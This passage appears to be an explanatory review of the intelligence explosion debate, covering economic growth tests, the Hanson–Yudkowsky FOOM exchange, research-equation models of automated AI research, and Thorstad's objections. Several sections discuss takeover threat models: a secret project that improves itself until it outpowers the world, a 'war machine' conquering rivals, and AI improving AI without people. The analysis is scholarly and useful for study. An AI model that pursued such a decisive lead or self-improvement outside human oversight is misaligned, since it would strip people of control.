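| Statistics hide rapid productivity growth outside information technology | There was no broad sign of this up to 2014 | Failed |

For the two tests that the data passed, Nordhaus estimated when growth might reach 20% a year, his definition of an economic singularity. In his simulation, this happens when capital receives about 80% of income. Capital's share was roughly 40% in 2015, and rising at 0.47 percentage points a year, it would take 85 years to reach 80%. He therefore put the date at about 2100, plus or minus 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach 80% of all capital. He concluded that "the Singularity is not near".

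The tests are good evidence that no such acceleration had begun by 2014, but weaker evidence about the projected dates. Capital's share can rise for reasons unrelated to computers, such as higher housing costs, and Nordhaus says the cause of the rise needs more research. The projections also assume the trends will continue in a straight line. Capital's share might also be a poor early indicator if AI had to reach a threshold of reliability before it could replace many workers.

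*Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the 2021 version also found no acceleration in wages and only a slow fall in the price of capital other than computers. One participant notes that the data cover a fairly short period and that the model makes strong assumptions about how technology would change. Davidson takes the results mainly as a reason to doubt explosive growth by 2050, which leaves open whether it comes later.

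### More researchers for each doubling

Steady progress in computing required a rapidly growing research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the growth each one produces. They calculate that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An earlier draft put the figure at 78, so the estimate depends heavily on how one measures research.

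Since chip density kept growing at about the same percentage rate, each researcher's contribution to that rate must have fallen about 18-fold, or 6.8% a year according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). The article interprets this as each researcher producing 18 times less economic value, but the paper measures percentage growth in density. Doubling every two years makes chips about a million times as dense after forty years. If 18 times as many researchers achieve this, each one adds nearly 60,000 times as many transistors per chip in a year as before. Ideas have therefore become harder to find if we measure progress in percentages, but not if we count the transistors added.

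Percentages are still the better measure for studying growth, because a thousand extra transistors were a large gain in 1971 and are negligible today. Crop research shows the same trend as chips. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the results, the number of researchers working on crop yields rose by between three and 25 times, depending on the crop, while yields kept improving at a fairly steady rate. Bloom and colleagues calculate that research effort across the American economy must double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at the same rate.

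Even so, the extra research needed for each doubling grew much more slowly in computing than in the economy as a whole. Research productivity in computing fell by 6.8% a year, so each two-year doubling of chip density needed about 14% more researchers than the one before. Income per person takes about 35 years to double at 2% a year, and research effort would have to rise more than sixfold over that period to sustain that growth. The comparison is approximate because it attributes all income growth to research, but the difference is large.

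Computing also had a feedback loop, because engineers used computers to design better chips. Their tools improved enormously over these decades, but companies still needed many more engineers. Without the better tools, the difficulty of research might have grown even faster.

### Replacing the person

The main reply to this record is that computers left human workers in place, whereas AI might not. Nordhaus himself regards steam, electricity and online shopping as ways to multiply human work, while the machines in a singularity would replace human intelligence. For example, flying a plane with one pilot instead of two doubles output per pilot, but flying it with none makes output per pilot infinite.

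Calculating machines took over only one mental task. In the nineteenth century, employers paid well for "lightning calculators", people who could add several columns of figures at once. Machines removed almost all demand for this skill after about 1900, but people still had to decide what to add up and what to do with the answer. New technology also kept creating tasks, such as programming, that people could do better than existing machines. An AI system that learned new tasks as quickly as people do would remove that advantage.

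However, replacing a worker does not by itself remove the other limits on production. If pilots account for 10% of the cost of a flight, an airline that needs no pilots can run at most 11% more flights for the same money, because it still has to pay for aircraft and fuel. AI would need robots for physical work as well as software for mental work to remove most weak links, and even then land and raw materials would remain scarce. Jones thinks AI could accelerate growth, but he expects these remaining tasks to delay the large gains. He and Tonetti find the same in simulations.

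Replacing people with computers could matter more in research, because research affects how quickly everything else improves. Suppose computers could do all the work of chip researchers, so that doubling computing power doubled the number of researchers a company could afford. The next doubling of chip density would need only about 14% more researchers, so progress would accelerate. If twice as many researchers always made twice as much progress, r in the growth equation would be about 1.8. But chip companies also have to build new factories and test their designs on real silicon. Cheaper thinking might reduce the number of tests they need, but they would still have to pay for each one.

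## Imagined explosions in tools, cities and general improvement

Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, yet no company or country has turned this loop into a lasting lead over everyone else. Hanson thinks many feedback loops work like this, and that the case for an intelligence explosion would sound much weaker if it were about anything other than intelligence. To test this, he kept the reasoning but replaced "intelligence" with "tools", "cities" and finally "betterness".

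### A company that improves its own tools

The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky opened in November 2008 with an imaginary company called UberTool. People use tools to improve other tools. A more accurate lathe, for example, helps a workshop make better measuring instruments, which help it make an even more accurate lathe. When such a cycle is short and each tool greatly improves the next, the whole set can improve very quickly for a while. These bursts usually run out, and Hanson counts only three lasting exceptions, the ones behind his growth modes.

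UberTool's founders believe they have found the tools for another burst. They plan to keep their main improvements secret, use them to make their own toolmakers more productive, and emerge only when their costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince a venture capitalist that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The prize would be so large that a tiny chance might justify investing.

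His real example is Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In a 1962 paper, Engelbart proposed using computers to increase people's ability to understand and solve complex problems. He wanted a whole way of working rather than "isolated clever tricks" (quoted in Nielsen 2015). In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, linked documents, video conferencing and email. His team spent years using its own tools to build better ones.

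Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world, but Hanson argues that it had what UberTool would need, including a very general technology, an unusually tight feedback loop and a long head start. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software would have saved it. He writes that useful tools also require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who make and use the tools.

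Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did not improve the minds that used them. A word processor saves a writer from retyping, but the hard part of writing is finding good ideas, which happens in brain processes that nobody can see or edit. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's work is dealing with the typewriter, the 20% gain he expected would be only 2%. In *Recursion, Magic*, Yudkowsky adds that general office productivity is irrelevant, because only "reinvestable improvement" helps people make still better tools.

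He also explains why a small team can't easily get ahead of the rest of the world. If better tools make its members 50% more productive, and this leads to a further gain of 10% and then another of 1%, the team becomes 67% more productive overall (1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01), but the outside world may have a thousand times as many people. The team also depends on outsiders for chips, electricity and most of its ideas. If it produces only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up its total progress by 0.5%.

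In both explanations of Engelbart's failure, most of what his team needed had to come from other people, so the case does little to settle the dispute. Yudkowsky's claim is about a tool that could do those people's thinking itself, which none of Engelbart's tools could. The team also lost its money before anyone could see how far a well-funded loop would go.

### A city rich enough to rule

Hanson's 2010 post *Is The City-ularity Near?* applies the argument to cities. It cites an estimate that the land around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002 and $28 trillion in 2006. A fivefold rise in four years suggests that the figures are unreliable, but the argument depends only on why the land is expensive. People pay to be in New York because of the other people there, so the value lies mostly in how the city is organised, which nobody understands well.

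Hanson imagines an explosion in city design, which he expects readers to find absurd. Some brilliant theorists work out a deep mathematical theory of cities and use it to design a new one. Each improvement attracts more people, which makes the next improvement more valuable. The theorists spend the trillions they earn on better theories, then on a war machine based on the same insights, and conquer everyone else. Real cities work well mainly because people have got many details right, and a planner who starts from scratch has to know in advance which changes are good. Hanson thinks minds are similar, because their parts depend on each other as closely as a city's inhabitants do.

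The comparison with city planning is weaker for testing, because a programmer can run many versions of a program and delete the bad ones, while a planner can try very few complete cities in a lifetime and people have to live in the failures. An AI project might therefore improve a mind quickly by trial and error, without a deep theory of minds. Its competitors could do the same, though, so easy testing is a better reason to expect fast progress than to expect one project to win.

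### A theory of betterness

The broadest version is *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), which appears in *Our Future*, a collection of Hanson's posts. It describes someone who discovers the basics of a grand theory of betterness and uses it to become healthier, richer, more attractive and better organised. This person also gets better at theories of betterness, and after several rounds can build a better business, political campaign or army and so rule the world, which would make it very important for the discoverer to be nice.

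Hanson's point is that intelligence, like betterness, is a collection of many useful abilities and not one specific ability. The three stories share the following steps:

1. A broad ability, such as making tools, running a city or thinking, has many parts.
2. One project discovers something that improves many of these parts at once.
3. The ability helps people to make discoveries, so the project soon finds further improvements.
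4. The rest of the world can't copy these improvements fast enough to keep up.
5. The project becomes more powerful than everyone else combined.

Hanson rejects step 2, except when the improvement comes from removing a handicap. A person on a strong sedative thinks badly about everything, and will improve at everything when it wears off. Otherwise, he says, theories that help people improve an ability usually apply to a narrow range of tasks, and theories that are both very general and useful are rare.

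He returned to this point in 2014, in a post about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He imagined somebody in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming, that it will be powerful and that it involves iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith who forges an industry alone, then waves it around in the city square and orders everyone to bow down. Real industry needed thousands of inventions, and thousands of people in thousands of places to use them. The example is a good warning against treating a broad ability as a single object because it has a single name, but it doesn't show that intelligence is as spread out as industry.

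Richard Loosemore, who defended the intelligence explosion in his essay with Goertzel, objected to the comparison itself. He argued that what makes a better cup of tea has nothing in common with what makes a better car, so there is no single mechanism that someone could improve to make everything better. But he thought intelligent behaviour may well have shared mechanisms, and that improving them would improve performance on many tasks. Hanson replied that most of the betterness people care about is mental, so a complete theory of intelligence would be nearly as broad as a theory of betterness.

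Loosemore is right that the stories can't refute an intelligence explosion. They show that steps 1 and 3 are not enough, because both hold for cities and tools. Whether step 2 holds for intelligence depends on facts about minds.

One such fact is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which looks like the effect of a single general ability. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage from *The Age of Em* in which Hanson disagrees. He thinks many separate mental modules contribute to each task, and this alone could produce the pattern. Suppose a mind has 100 modules that vary in quality independently, and each task uses a random 50 of them. Any two tasks then share about 25 modules, half of what each uses, so people's scores on them have a correlation of about 0.5. Yet no module is general, and greatly improving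 all the scores would mean improving dozens of modules.

### What general-purpose models show

Large language models have made step 2 look much more plausible than it did in 2011. Developers train a large network on a huge amount of text, then train it further on examples and rewards. This one broad method produces a model that can write programs, translate, solve mathematical problems and answer legal questions. Larger or better-trained models are usually better at all of these.

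*Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) discusses measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates the length of task, measured by the time a person would need, that a model can complete half the time. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, this was 2 hours and 17 minutes on the main set of tasks. At 80% reliability the length fell to 26 minutes, but it doubled about as quickly over time. METR found broadly similar trends in other fields, although it had less data there. Models do better on clearly defined tasks that are easy to score, so these figures probably overstate their ability on messier work. Companies may have trained models separately for each field, in which case some of the shared progress came from many efforts at once.

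Hanson had argued that a system good at many tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, more than a small project could invent. Training partly avoids this problem because the network learns the details from data, so programmers don't have to write each one. Hanson expected people to supply much more of the knowledge by hand. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff had spent years entering facts and rules into a database, and predicted that AI systems would be able to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary human writing, but the opposite happened. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of both men's predictions, counts Cyc as a clear win for Yudkowsky, who had called most of it bogus.

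Yudkowsky also expected AI systems with human-like skill to be general. He thought a system that could do biology research as people do, but could not learn other jobs, would be like a world economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs. Today's models match this expectation fairly well, although their abilities are more uneven than a person's.

The same models count against Yudkowsky's view that progress would be sudden and local. He guessed in 2008 that a roughly human-level mind could run on an ordinary desktop computer of the time. According to the 2023 review, the computing power used to train AI systems doubled every six months between 2012 and 2020, a total increase of about 65,000-fold, and the extra power was nearly always essential to the gains. Yudkowsky also expected AI projects to differ too much in design to share many improvements. Most of the field settled on a single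 design, the transformer, and improvements to it help with speech, images and text. The review counts both results in Hanson's favor, since he had stressed computing power and expected designs to converge.

Some commenters on the review disagreed. They pointed out that companies still train most new models largely from scratch, rather than actively trading mental content as Hanson had imagined. One commenter thought that researchers in 2008 would have made more progress with today's papers than with today's chips.

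"All at once" can mean across many abilities or within a short time, and Step 5 requires both. General-purpose models have improved across many abilities, which Hanson thought very hard to achieve, but this took years and great expense. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, J. Storrs Hall described a slower loop that fits this record. He expected money and talent to move into AI once it began to work, as they did into aviation after the Wright brothers flew in France. In this loop, better results attract more money, and no machine has to redesign itself.

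In 2008 Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that AI would progress smoothly up to average human ability, driven by researchers and running on huge amounts of hardware. He said such progress would count against his view to some degree. He ruled out smooth progress continuing well past the smartest people without an explosion. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes AI as becoming a bit more useful every month for years, which matches the path he thought unlikely. But according to a later update to the piece, many experts suddenly began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion in early 2026. Smooth progress while people do most of the research is weak evidence about what happens once AI systems do it.

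Others still expect a sudden and local takeoff from a different kind of AI. *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay from June 2025, predicts that a far more powerful type of AI that needs much less computing power will appear in a world that is not ready for it. A commenter replied that any new method would first work on a massive scale, so somebody with a much larger cluster of chips would have used it to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on one gaming chip. That seems likely if computing power can make up for an immature method, as it has with language models. The argument would fail if the method depended on an insight that no amount of computing power could replace.

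### Old patterns and new causes

Hanson bases his comparisons on ideas tested in familiar cases. He argues that anyone can invent a theory to fit an unfamiliar event, so people should test their ideas where there is plenty of evidence and apply only the ones that pass to unfamiliar cases. He relies on economists' ideas about growth because thousands of researchers have checked them against each other and against data for decades. The cases being compared only have to be alike in ways that matter for the question. A mask may resemble a hammer to someone choosing decorations with similar colours, but not to someone who has to drive in a nail.

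Yudkowsky thinks the right way to make a forecast depends on the problem. Engineers could calculate the path of the first moon rocket before its launch because they knew exactly how each part would behave. In ordinary projects, where planners are usually too optimistic, an outside view based on similar projects does better than a detailed plan. For something truly new, he argues, people can't agree on which past cases are similar, so the outside view fails as well. They then have to reason roughly about causes and settle for conclusions without numbers, such as "this should speed up".

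Yudkowsky's main example is Moore's law. All the data come from a period when human engineers, whose brains ran at a constant speed, did the research. The number of transistors on a chip might depend on time, on how much companies invest or on how much thinking researchers do. These explanations fit the past about equally well, but they lead to different predictions if researchers start to think a million times faster. Yudkowsky would not try to predict the new rate, but he would be indignant if progress did not speed up.

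Hanson replied by comparing such predictions to the sales forecasts of internet start-ups. If a company studies many models of demand and finds that sales stay flat in half of them and explode in the other half, its investors should still be sceptical, because very few million-dollar investments ever return billions. Imagining a loop that explodes is likewise weak evidence that a real one will. Yudkowsky answered that a few companies, such as Google, do explode, so no general law rules it out.

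Hanson admitted limits to his own method. He gave a 25% to 50% chance that his series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before. When Yudkowsky asked which tested ideas could have predicted the rise of humans, Hanson said that an observer at the time might not have had enough evidence.

Yudkowsky argues convincingly that research should speed up if researchers think much faster, and that a record containing only human researchers can't show by how much. Hanson agrees that progress would speed up, but thinking speed doesn't explain why one project would leave the others behind, since the others could run fast minds too. The history of how inventions spread is more useful for answering that question.

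The 2023 review judges that Hanson's predictions did somewhat better overall and recommends his habit of relying on tested ideas. Readers disputed so many of its verdicts that one compared the original predictions to astrology. There were few clear forecasts to score, so the record only slightly supports either method.

### Faster growth without a single winner

Hanson expects machines to eventually become better than people at nearly all mental tasks, and he thinks the world economy might then double in a month or less. But he denies that one small project could go, within months, from a tiny share of the world's resources to more power than everyone else combined. In 2008 he put the chance of such a sudden rise by a single hand-coded AI below 1%, and he thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

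Suppose a project has a millionth of the world's resources. To match the rest of the world, it has to double about 20 more times than the rest does. To do this in ten weeks, it must gain a doubling on everyone else every three and a half days. If the project and the world both double every month, both grow very fast, but the project's share stays at one in a million. Feedback therefore helps a project take over only if it works much better inside the project than outside.

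Hanson listed conditions that would give one competitor a large lead, including success that depends on a few crucial design choices, little need to buy from others and few leaks of information. Our form of life met such conditions well enough to eliminate every other form on Earth, if there were any. Farming and industry spread far more widely, which he attributes mainly to leaks and shared standards. A project can try to prevent leaks by working in secret, but it then gives up the sales that could pay for its growth. Yudkowsky added that a lead also depends on how quickly a competitor can turn its results into improvements to itself.

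Hanson's position doesn't imply that AI is safe. In *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*, he replaced the word "AI" with "descendants" in a warning about AI by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. He argued that the worry was the same whether the descendants' power came from intelligence or physical strength. When change speeds up, older generations live to see younger ones with more power and different values. The blogger who reposted the comment objected that people could also call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus their descendant, and that this wouldn't be a reason to treat it like a child.

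## AI that does research, including research on AI

Tools and cities improve only when people improve them. An AI system that could do an AI researcher's job would be able to improve AI without people, and most current arguments that AI is special depend on the resulting feedback loop. The usual model of this loop comes from the economics of research. It does not require machines to surpass human intelligence, or even to become more intelligent than they were at the start.

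### More efficient software as more researchers

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work a system of a given ability gets out of each unit of computing power. Let L be the research labour that goes into improving it. The standard equation for research, which Kremer took from Jones in different notation, is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord's paper of August 2026, shows what happens when AI does all the research:

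1. The amount of AI labour is the amount of computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software. So L = C × A.
2. Putting this into the equation gives dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1−β).
3. If computing power stays fixed, δ × C^λ is a constant. The rest is A^(1+λ−β), so this is the growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β.

Growth is therefore hyperbolic if λ is larger than β. For example, suppose λ is 0.75 and efficiency initially grows 100% a year. Then r is 1.25 if β is 0.5, and 0.75 if β is 1.

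| Years from the start | Efficiency if r = 1.25 | Efficiency if r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 16 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 256 | 9.4 |
| 4 | infinite | 16 |

In the first case, the first three doublings take 7.6, 6.4 and 5.4 months. In the second, they take 9.1, 10.8 and 12.8 months. The second loop is slowing, but it still makes the software 16 times as efficient in four years.

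Nobody has measured λ and β in a world where AI does all the research, so researchers estimate their ratio from the past. When research effort and software both grow at steady rates, λ/β is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. A ratio above 1 means that r is also above 1. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson conclude that the ratio is probably above 1, because software has improved faster than research effort has grown. (Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

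A later Forethought estimate puts the ratio at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If λ is 0.75, r is about 1.13, with a range from −0.13 to 1.54, so the loop could soon fade or it could explode. The case also depends on software being unusually easy to improve. For technology in general, figures from Bloom and his colleagues give a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4, so the ratio is only 0.31.

Ord points out that this is a model of a labour explosion, in which the number of AI researchers grows while each one's ability stays the same. He regards it as a rough lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects to treating labour and ability as interchangeable. If more labour always made up for less ability, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford,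 who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper argues that this is implausible, and separates efficiency from capability, which it measures as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. This is a sensible correction, and it gives intelligence a role that the simpler model leaves out, since a thousand systems that can't choose a good experiment would not replace one researcher who can.

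### Software, chips and factories

AI could also raise C, the computing power. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, describes three loops. In the first, AI writes better AI software. In the second, it designs better chips and the machines that make them. In the third, robots build more chip factories and do all the work those factories depend on, including mining raw materials. The table gives each loop's possible gain in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency.

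| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates on its own | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months, to train a new model | About 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months, to adapt factories and make the chips | About 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years, to build factories | About 80% | A hundred-thousandfold |

The chances assume that regulation, war and other human obstacles don't interfere. The chance of acceleration is about 75% for the first two loops together and about 90% for all three. The figure for chip production assumes energy captured on Earth. Capturing all the sun's energy would raise it by a further factor of a billion.

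The software loop has the shortest delay and the weakest evidence that it would keep accelerating. The chip production loop is the slowest, but the reasoning behind it is the simplest. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, unless raw materials become too scarce. That would hold even if the robots never became any cleverer, so the loop that Forethought considers most likely to accelerate could do so without Good's ultraintelligent machine.

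Past progress gives some support to the estimate for chip technology. Doubling research on computing hardware has led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar. That agrees with the 14% increase in researchers for each doubling of chip density, since five such increases nearly double the number of researchers. But the research included experiments and equipment as well as thinking, and AI would at first provide only the thinking. Chips could also improve only about a hundredfold with current kinds of design. The rest of the millionfold gain would require getting close to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary computing needs to erase information.

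The trillionfold gain for software is much more speculative. A person's brain performs roughly 10^24 calculations while learning everything an adult knows. If the first AI to match the best human experts takes 10^29 calculations to train, it will be 100,000 times less efficient than a brain, so we know a gain of that size is possible. The remaining ten-million-fold gain would require learning more efficiently than a brain, and no existing system shows that this is possible.

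These loops need not run at the same time. In one scenario that Forethought finds plausible, AI quickly improves software about a thousandfold, then progress stalls and becomes rapid again only years later, when chips and factories catch up. The three loops would also spread power differently. One company with enough chips might run the software loop alone, whereas chip production involves firms in many countries. Hanson's doubts about a single winner therefore apply more strongly to the slower loops.

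### The time each round takes

The growth equation leaves out the time it takes to train and deploy an AI system before it can contribute. It treats improvement as continuous, so that each gain immediately helps to produce the next. Ord defines a feedback loop's generation time as the time it takes to complete one cycle, and he shows that generation time determines whether growth can reach a vertical asymptote, a date at which the curve becomes infinite.

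Suppose each generation takes three months, and a system with efficiency A produces a successor with efficiency A + A². Starting from 1, efficiency is 2 after three months, then 6, then 42, then 1,806 after a year, and more than ten trillion after eighteen months. This is far faster than exponential growth, but efficiency is finite on every date because it has grown by a finite number of finite steps. In the growth equation with the same starting values, r = 2 and efficiency reaches infinity after three months, when the step-by-step version has only doubled.

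A loop can reach infinity by a certain date only if it goes round infinitely many times before then, which requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AI would take over the research behind Moore's law. If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. If the generations instead took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total length would grow without limit, and the loop would not reach infinity by any date.

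Ord's theorem requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and the improvements to add up to an infinite one. Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for missing the other. In Solomonoff's example, each generation could add the same small amount and growth would still become infinite after four years. With a fixed generation time, no amount of improvement per generation would make growth infinite in a finite time.

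A strong feedback loop with real delays therefore normally produces growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite. If a system improves by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, its percentage growth rate rises forever, but its level stays finite at every date. Anyone who assumed the simple equation would mistake these figures for hyperbolic growth.

Ord thinks generation times can fall a long way but not to zero. An AI system can rewrite the tools and instructions around a fixed model in seconds, but such changes soon run out unless the model improves too. Training a better model takes months, and replacing the most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades. He suggests growth might have four phases. It starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, then accelerates as AI shortens each generation. Once generations can't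 get shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and finally levels off.

People living through a ten-trillionfold gain in eighteen months would not be reassured that it was finite, so the distinction between infinite and very fast growth matters less to them than to a mathematician. Ord makes a similar point about much milder cases. If AI makes research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress happens each year. His result is useful in practice because it identifies something to measure, and he suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times. He also warns that no one can tell from growth over a limited period whether an explosion will follow. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) studies how early an observer could tell acceleration from steady exponential growth, using the same research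 equation with random shocks added.

### Research effort that grows 25-fold a year

AI could also speed up technology by adding to the world's research workforce, whether or not AI research on AI leads to an intelligence explosion. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the number of human researchers, adjusted for skill, grows by about 4% a year. On the trends they describe, AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold.

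They describe AI effort as growing 600 times faster than human effort, dividing its annual growth of 2,400% (a 25-fold increase) by human effort's 4%. This exaggerates the difference because growth compounds. AI effort doubles about every 11 weeks and human effort about every 18 years, so AI effort doubles roughly 80 times as often.

Even so, people would notice little until AI effort became a sizeable part of the total. Suppose human effort starts at 100 and AI effort at 1. Total effort goes from 101 to 129 in the first year, to 733 in the second and to almost 16,000 in the third. As with steam power in Britain, the total accelerates even though each part grows at a constant rate, because the faster-growing part starts small and comes to dominate the total.

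This argument holds even if r is not above 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the discouraging figures for technology in general, λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, and still find that research effort would have to rise only about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century of ordinary progress. In their conservative scenario, AI has no software feedback loop and companies can't make training runs larger, but AI effort still grows fivefold a year. That would produce more than 300 years of progress in ten years, if research required only thinking.

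Research also requires experiments, equipment and waiting. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that mathematics, computer science and other fields with few experiments could speed up enough to raise the average, and that researchers with almost unlimited time to think would design better experiments and get more from old data. The second answer is stronger, because faster progress in one field does not always make up for slow progress in another. New theorems don't make up for a lack of new drugs, for example. Better use of data, however, can replace a lot of laboratory work. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has produced more than 200 million predictions. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a year of its output would have taken experimenters about 80 years, although AlphaFold doesn't explain how or why a protein folds as it does.

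A more basic worry is that huge numbers of researchers may be unable to work in parallel. In one version, which MacAskill and Moorhouse credit to the economist Philip Trammell, the speed of progress rises with the logarithm of research effort. Ten million times as much effort then makes progress only about 13 times faster, compared with nearly 180,000 times faster at first if λ = 0.75. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises the same problem for AI research. The usual estimates of λ come from periods when the number of researchers grew by a few per cent a year, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a ten-million-fold increase.

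### Loops that strengthen each other

A feedback loop that is too weak to cause explosive growth alone can still contribute to it. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors that make each other more productive, along with an economic loop in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of these loops outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

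In a simplified case with two sectors, software and chip research can together sustain an explosion that neither could sustain alone. Suppose doubling research effort makes software 0.7 doublings more efficient and chips 0.5 doublings faster. AI labour depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip speed, so together they add 1.2 doublings of labour, and an explosion requires more than one.

In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth then becomes infinite within six years. The model must have stopped working by that date, for the reasons Ord gives, but growth in the simulation is already rapid before then.

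They also consider bottlenecks, the tasks that AI can't yet do and that limit the pace of research. The explosion they describe can still happen if AI takes over more of these tasks quickly enough, because each task it automates raises the limit set by the rest. Critics doubt that AI will take over tasks that quickly, because the last ones may be the hardest to automate.

### Thorstad's objections and the replies

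The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, is willing to assume that AI may come close to human intelligence. He objects to the idea that machines will then improve until they exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. He first argues that this is improbable enough to need very strong evidence, since growth would have to stay fast through many rounds of improvement. World population, for example, grew hyperbolically, but only for a time. *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical critics, argues that a weaker claim has better support and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. It also defends the strong claim with evidence about growth, but by retreating to a weaker version it concedes to Thorstad how much the strong one demands.

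Thorstad's second objection is that good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, adjusted for inflation. He argues that the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the researchers, so AI researchers will face it too. Eth and Davidson accept this and include it in their model as β, but they disagree with him about whether AI labour can grow fast enough to overcome it. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe what happens if it can't. The first AI researchers produce a generation that performs twice as well, but that generation improves the next by only 50%. If each gain were half the one before, performance would never reach five times the original level.

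Thorstad's third objection is that one process that resists improvement can hold back everything that depends on it. His fourth is that progress faces physical constraints, since transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Forethought's figures for the possible gains answer the fourth objection only in part, because they concern how far the laws of nature might allow progress to go. Thorstad is also concerned that the need for energy, materials and factories that take years to build could slow progress long before it reached those limits.

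His fifth objection is that intelligence has risen much more slowly than computing power. Between 1972 and 2022 the number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold, yet few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains. Games are weaker evidence than they seem, because a linear rise in a chess program's Elo rating is an exponential rise in its odds of winning. The objection also doesn't apply to the labour model, which requires more AI researchers but not more intelligent ones. But anyone who concludes that many more researchers would produce vastly more intelligent machines still has to explain why.

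Chalmers had offered one explanation, that a more intelligent designer can always design a proportionately more intelligent system. He pointed out that Alan Turing had helped to invent the computer with only a modest advantage in intelligence over the average person. Thorstad replies that this is a single example, chosen from a time when the easy improvements had not yet been used up. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. This criticism is convincing, and Ord's mathematics extends it by showing that returns from a limited stretch of progress cannot establish whether a loop will explode.

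### Signs of the loop so far

AI systems already do some research on AI. Ord notes that they have found better methods for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices and helped write the code for new AI systems. AI companies have reported that using AI speeds up their research, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. But AI could do a large share of the research without speeding it up much. If AI did a quarter of a company's research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be only a third faster. The effect could be larger if AI also did useful work that nobody would otherwise have done.

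Tests of research skill are more direct, though narrow. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse reported that the best systems could match experts on machine-learning problems with a time limit of up to about four hours. Each problem was self-contained and gave quick feedback, whereas researchers in a laboratory have to choose between directions, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for an experiment to finish. They may also need to train a large model to test an idea, and a good result on a small model may not carry over to a bigger one.

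### A difference in kind or in speed

Feedback alone does not set AI apart. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that most technologies arguably have some feedback effects. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful office photocopier, released in 1959. It saved trips to the library for researchers, including those at Xerox designing the next photocopier. This feedback faded almost at once because copying documents was such a small part of their work.

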